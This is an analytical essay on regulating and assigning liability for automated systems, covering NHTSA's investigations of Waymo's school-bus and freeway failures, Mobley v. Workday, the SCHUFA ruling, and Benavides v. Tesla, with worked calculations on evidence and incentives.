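NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, followed if necessary by an engineering analysis, and demand information from the company. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, the agency asked for video, planned paths, software versions and the criteria remote staff used to let a car go. It also asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the rate of violations. A company that fails to answer fully risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

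If the company or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, the company must report it and offer a remedy. A driverless taxi company often owns every affected car and can update them all within days, so the recall may come after the repair. Its main effect is then legal, because it puts the company's explanation on the public record and gives NHTSA a specific remedy to question. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which acknowledges a different Waymo recall, NHTSA asks for eight quarterly status reports followed by three annual ones.

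### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights on, its stop arm out and a crossing arm extended from its front bumper. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency knew of only this incident, but it considered earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

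NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", a group that included school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

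According to this account, the cars recognised the bus, but their software wrongly predicted what the bus driver intended to do and prioritised clearing the road over staying stopped. A test of whether the cars stayed stopped might have found the fault before release if it had included scenes where a car appeared to be in the bus's way, but a test of whether they could recognise a school bus would have missed it.

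Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, and says it found the event through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to update the cars before its next regular release, and it did so in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked no collisions and 12 traffic citations to the fault, with the citations all falling between 25 September and 14 November.

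By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, which was keeping its own count, had written to Waymo about 19 incidents and asked the company to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses. In one incident, Claims Journal reports, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall.

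According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend its service near schools because it considered its fixes sufficient. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a company statement that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

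There was already some reason to doubt the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the district had counted five violations in November and one on 1 December. Cars still waiting for the update could have been involved in the November violations, but not in the December one. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a bus in Austin after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The NTSB mentions another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

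On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (also reported in St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

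Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't prove that it failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 50 more weeks passed before the query. If there were, for example, 18 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by 75%, from 2 to 0.5. A proper comparison would also account for school holidays, the size of the fleet and the number of stopped buses the cars met. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can make that comparison without the confidential figures.

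Waymo's reply is also weak evidence, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and an authority acts on it. The first event listed in Waymo's own recall report, for example, did not lead to a citation. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March. Waymo could make a much stronger case by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars had met each month and how many they had passed illegally.

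Later incidents may also have had different causes. The recall fixed a fault in how the software set its priorities, but the remote worker's wrong answer in January could have let a car proceed even if that fix worked perfectly. The danger to a child beside the bus is the same whatever the cause, so NHTSA has good reason to examine every way a car can pass a bus, as it said it would when it set out to determine what caused the later incidents.

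### The freeway recalls and California's restriction

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs at freeway construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again.

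Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone, too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because a car may identify two dangers correctly and still drive into one to avoid the other. Waymo's fix changed the software's priorities, improved its recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

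Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November three cars entered the construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

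California's DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November by changing the company's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department told KQED that the repeated incidents were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued after earlier restrictions and corrections (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). It will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

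On 19 November Waymo filed its two federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. The recall for manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for manual traffic control on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

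The state acted two days after the Burlingame incident, before Waymo had filed a recall and without waiting for a crash. It could do this because a regulator can narrow a company's permit while the company looks for the cause. Under the restriction, Waymo must also show that its correction works before its cars return. In the school-bus case, the cars stayed in service, and nearly a year after the fix NHTSA was still trying to find out whether it had worked. A drawback of restrictions is that they move trips to human drivers or slower roads.

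### What each regime can detect

| Regime | What it can detect | How soon | Who supplies the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Different selection rates by sex and race | At the yearly audit | Employer or developer, through an auditor |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Poor testing or oversight, and illegal discrimination if someone notices it | Before release, then within 15 days of learning of an incident | Developer and employer |
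| Standing General Order | Crashes | Five days for the most serious | Company |
| NHTSA investigation and recall | Dangerous behaviour, with or without a crash | Weeks to years | Mostly the company, with complaints and news reports |
| California's driverless permit | Weaknesses in an application, and repeated incidents later | Before release, then possibly within days | Company, police and the public |

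None of these checks reliably detects a false rejection. An impact ratio can show that a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, but not which of the rejected women were suitable. The hospital's tool could have perfect ratios every year and still underrate applicants with unusual job titles, as long as it did so equally for men and women.

Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with software updates. Waymo's August 2025 release was causing violations within days of reaching most of its fleet. If a hiring tool's developer introduced a similar fault the day after an audit, an employer with 1,000 applications a month would process about 12,000 before the next audit. Auditing again after every major update would shorten the delay. The employer could also calculate impact ratios each month from data it already has, although this would still not measure validity.

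In every regime, the company under scrutiny supplies most of the data. The school-bus case is unusual because outsiders had their own evidence. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the district could count violations without asking Waymo. Rejected applicants have no comparable evidence, but a city could create some by running its own correspondence studies with invented applications. The city would not need the employer's records or the employer's opinion on whether the tool is covered. It could also send clearly stronger and weaker applications to check whether the employer's process picks out applicants with the advertised qualifications.

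## When a recommendation counts as a decision

Whether New York City's audit law covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. Courts face a similar question when someone sues over an output that harmed them. The company that made the system usually argues that the system only gives advice and a person decides, while the injured person argues that the advice determined the outcome.

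Both can be partly right. The hospital set the weights and the number of files its recruiters opened, so its choices contributed to the office coordinator's rejection. But the developer's model produced the wrong estimate of her experience, and no recruiter looked at it.

### How to tell advice from a decision

The simplest test of whether a recommendation counts as a decision is whether a person looked at the case. Software can log which files a recruiter opened and for how long. If nobody opened a candidate's file, the AI output determined the outcome, even if the contract calls it a recommendation. An opened file doesn't prove that the recruiter made the decision, since they may have approved the output without reading further.

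Another test is how often people override the output, but the rate depends on which cases are counted. Suppose recruiters open the tool's top 100 files out of 1,000 and reject 20 of those applicants. They overrode the tool in 20% of the files they opened, in 2% of all applications, and in none of the 900 it ranked lower. In court, the employer and an applicant ranked 400th could therefore cite different rates, 20% and zero, and both would be accurate. A low rate can also mean that recruiters rightly trust an accurate tool.

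The most informative test is whether a different output would have changed the outcome. An employer could estimate this by giving recruiters copies of the same files with randomly chosen scores:

influence = share rejected with a low score − share rejected with a high score

If recruiters reject 90% of the files when the score is low and 40% when it is high, the influence is 50 percentage points, so the score settled the outcome for at least half of the files. By a similar measure, the severely biased recommendations in the University of Washington experiment had an influence of 81 points on choices for well-paid jobs. Influence is an average, so a court deciding one applicant's case would still have to work out whether the recruiter would have rejected her anyway.

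Whether a recommendation counts as a decision also depends on what happens when nobody acts. A candidate's score has no effect until a recruiter or a rule uses it, but a Level 2 car's steering takes effect unless the driver stops it. A driver who does nothing has in practice accepted the system's choice, perhaps without knowing there was one.

### Derek Mobley's claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down.

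His allegations appear in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. He alleges that Workday's tools learn from biased data and could infer his race and age from his CV, which lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He also says that some employers required personality tests that put people with depression at a disadvantage.

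A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance, the probability of 100 failures would be:

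0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

That makes the chance of 100 straight rejections about 1 in 2,700. For someone with a 3% chance of success each time, it would be about 1 in 20. Some of the platform's many users would therefore be rejected 100 times even without bias. The time of the rejection email is better evidence, but only that the rejection was automatic. An employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could also trigger a rejection in the middle of the night.

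### Why a software vendor may be an employer's agent

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they make a plausible case.

US discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that these laws did not cover it because it only supplied software. Judge Lin held that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants. She also held that it makes no difference whether the company does this work with people or with software.

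Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its product only carries out the employer's rule. By that reasoning, the age limits alleged in the iTutorGroup case would be the employer's responsibility alone. The hospital's tool did more than carry out the employer's rule, because the hospital chose the weights but the model judged how much relevant experience each applicant had.

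She also described a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool without telling them that it screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't be discriminating intentionally, because they wouldn't know, and the vendor would also escape liability unless it could be held liable as the employers' agent.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it didn't find candidates for employers. The main remaining claim was adverse impact (which US courts call disparate impact), which doesn't require intent.

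### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. The collective covers those who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets two conditions for such a denial. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and either the employer must have received that result or Workday's software must have rejected the person automatically.

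Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, so nobody could belong to the group. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She said a person rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

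Whether a label counts as a decision depends on what the employer does with it. A "good" label ends an application if recruiters read only the "strong" files, but even a "low" label is just advice if they read everything. This variation supports Workday's argument that a court would have to examine each employer separately. Lin answered that the central claim concerns the whole system. If its scores put older applicants at a disadvantage overall, those applicants had to compete on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gave the scores.

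On this view, an applicant can ask the court to stop the practice without proving that she would have got the job. Her qualifications could still affect any claim for compensation. The standard for provisional approval was low, and the only immediate effect was that other applicants would be told about the case and could join it.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't, HR Dive (2026) reports. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could therefore still end the federal age claims without anyone having established whether the tools are biased.

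*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling of 22 June 2026, which allowed claims under California's employment law. Judge Lin held that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. HR Dive reports that she noted Workday had not disputed that it designs, trains and operates its tools in California. She also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the tools screen people out using signs of illness such as medical leave. But she struck out another plaintiff's new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

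The June ruling makes it harder for Workday to defend against the California claims by pointing to its customers' role, but the company can still try to show that its tools played no real part in the rejections.

### What each side argues now

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. They allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They say that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, and that the tools therefore favour applicants who resemble those staff. They also say that rejections within hours raise doubts about whether anyone read the applications.

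Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the nationwide classes and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. In the other, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them.

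Workday supports this with figures on the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. Of these, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, so only about 18% used one. This is a good reason to doubt that the AI scored most applications. It is a weaker reason to doubt that it scored most people, because many of them applied widely. If 18% of employers used a feature and someone applied to ten of them at random, the chance that at least one did is:

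1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

Employers may have used a feature for only some jobs, which would lower the figure. The calculation also can't show which applicants the AI scored, which the plaintiffs have to prove.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence because more than 90% of applications fail anyway, so both groups would mostly reject applicants even if the AI made things worse for older people. A useful comparison would need the pass rates of older and younger applicants.

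Neither side has presented such rates. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data obtained from the case doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is a serious gap in the plaintiffs' case, but it exists partly because others hold the records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to produce its customers' applicant data because it didn't control that data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some subpoenaed employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. A year earlier, Workday had told the court that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with their consent, look up an applicant's match result.

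Workday told HR Dive that its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. If that is true, it helps rebut a claim of deliberate bias, but it doesn't rule out adverse impact. A model with no field labelled "age" can still score a 1995 graduation date, which suggests an applicant's age.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Records from a sample of employers could show whether recruiters opened the files and how often they disagreed with the labels. Employers switched the features on at different times, so a researcher could also compare older applicants' success before and after each employer did so, using similar employers without the features as a control.

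### A credit score that was already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice settled a similar dispute in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company, sent the lender her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

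The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. The court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

Like Lin, the EU judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the same court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how their data affected the result, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

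This reasoning applies to hiring tools if recruiters rarely consider candidates who score below a cutoff. But SCHUFA produces scores on its own account, while a hiring vendor might process data only on an employer's instructions, in which case the duties would fall mainly on the employer. SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its customers don't treat the score as decisive on its own, so whether a lender does can be disputed in each case.

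### Eightfold's scores and Connecticut's law

A suit filed in California in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, avoids much of this dispute. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered information about applicants from unverified outside sources and ranked them by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants or its customers provide.

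The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that plans to reject someone even partly because of such a report must first give them a copy. The person can dispute mistakes, and the company that wrote the report must normally investigate within 30 days. The company must also follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.

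This would help the office coordinator more than a discrimination claim would. She could see that the tool had underestimated her experience and send the hospital a reference before it filled the job. If a tenth of the applicants below the cutoff sent in corrections, recruiters could read them in about the time it would take to check a random tenth of those applicants' files. The corrections would probably reveal more mistakes, because applicants know their own records. But the claim is unproven. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, mentions the suit in late November but reports no ruling.

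Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, an employer in Connecticut can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. The law covers scores, ranks and recommendations that are a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning they meaningfully alter the outcome. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Duties to tell applicants about the tools take effect in October 2027.

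| Case or law | How much the output must matter | Who may be responsible | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobley v. Workday | The tool takes part in rejecting or recommending applicants | Vendor, as the employer's agent | No finding of discrimination |
| SCHUFA | The recipient "draws strongly" on the score | Company that calculates the score | Decided in 2023 |
| Eightfold | The employer relies on the score at least in part | Vendor, with separate duties for the employer | Unproven allegations |
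| Connecticut | The output meaningfully alters the outcome | Employer | In force since 1 October |

None of these standards requires the software to have acted alone, so an employer or vendor can't avoid them just by having a person approve the result at the end.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, the maker of his car's software. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, but the car went straight through at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

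McGee admitted he hadn't been watching the road. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. He had already settled with the victims, so the trial concerned only Tesla.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and the company said no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, didn't monitor them closely enough and exaggerated what the system could do. They also accused Tesla of withholding the car's data, which their own expert had recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake about whether the data existed.

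The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

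Benavides resembles a job rejection that no recruiter reads, because McGee, though legally the driver, wasn't looking when the car reached the junction. Tesla's best point is that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system, but that doesn't show he knew what was ahead. The jury treated his inattention both as a serious fault and as something Tesla should have designed for. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that telling drivers to pay attention may not fully protect a carmaker from liability.

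### When there is no driver to blame

If a driverless taxi had caused the same crash, nobody inside could have been assigned 67% of the blame. The company would be the obvious target for the whole claim, unless another road user shared the blame, as the driver of the Nissan did in the Cruise crash. Remote staff don't change this much, because employers are generally responsible for mistakes their employees make at work. A company that uses contractors may be better able to dispute responsibility for their mistakes.

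Test vehicles with a safety operator are hard to classify. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The operator deserved blame for neglecting the road, but Uber had delayed the software's braking and disconnected Volvo's automatic braking, and the operator could change neither.

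Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in advance. When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and a designated company is responsible instead. The person in the seat is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the vehicle properly requests it.

### Whether liability leads to earlier checks

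A company that cares only about cost will pay for a check if it costs less than the liability it prevents:

cost of the check < harm prevented × share of that harm the company has to pay for

Suppose a check on a hiring tool would prevent 1,000 unlawful rejections, each costing an applicant $10,000, for a total harm of $10 million. If only one applicant in 500 finds out, sues and wins, the company expects to pay $20,000, so a $50,000 check isn't worth it to the company. If all 1,000 can sue together, the company could owe the full $10 million, and the check is cheap by comparison. Lin's decision on whether applicants can sue as a group may therefore affect vendors' behaviour more than any single applicant's case could. Group claims also carry a risk, because a vendor with a fair tool may pay to settle a very large one.

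Discrimination law also covers only some errors. If the tool underrates unusual job titles equally across protected groups, the office coordinator has no claim, so liability gives the vendor no reason to fix that mistake.

Lawsuits can prompt companies to test their tools but also keep the results private. The magistrate judge in Mobley's case ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm, advise companies to organise their own testing in the same way. Such tests could still lead a vendor to correct its tool, but applicants, employers and researchers can't check them. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to test regularly, keep records and negotiate for access to the vendor's bias tests. If enough customers insisted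 on that access, it would do more to open the tests to outside checking than the lawsuit has so far.

Harm leads to payment much more reliably in driving than in hiring, because a death rarely goes unnoticed. But liability is slow. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and by then NHTSA's investigation had already led Tesla to tighten its driver monitoring through a 2023 recall of two million cars. Spread over those cars, the award comes to about $120 each. That amount could easily justify blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, but there is no clear evidence that the verdict caused any particular change.

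### Reviewers in name only

The main objection to this kind of liability is that a firm may respond by adding a person instead of improving the system. This costs little if the reviews are quick. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds approving each of 1,000 rejections needs less than six hours, compared with more than 80 hours at five minutes each. The employer can then say that a human made every decision, and can blame the recruiter if one turns out badly.

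The objection is strongest where the law applies only to fully automated decisions. It is weaker under the Connecticut law and the SCHUFA judgment, because a reviewer who always follows the score does not change its influence. A nominal reviewer would not necessarily help Workday either, since Lin's reasoning covers tools that take part in someone else's decision. It would help a vendor much more if its customers' recruiters read the files and often disagreed with the score.

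Courts and regulators could ask employers for reading times and override rates, but both are easy to manipulate. Recruiters can leave files open on a screen, and a manager can raise the override rate by telling them to reverse one recommendation in ten, which would make decisions worse if the tool is usually right. A test that randomly changes the scores on some files is harder to cheat, as long as the recruiters can't tell which files are tests.
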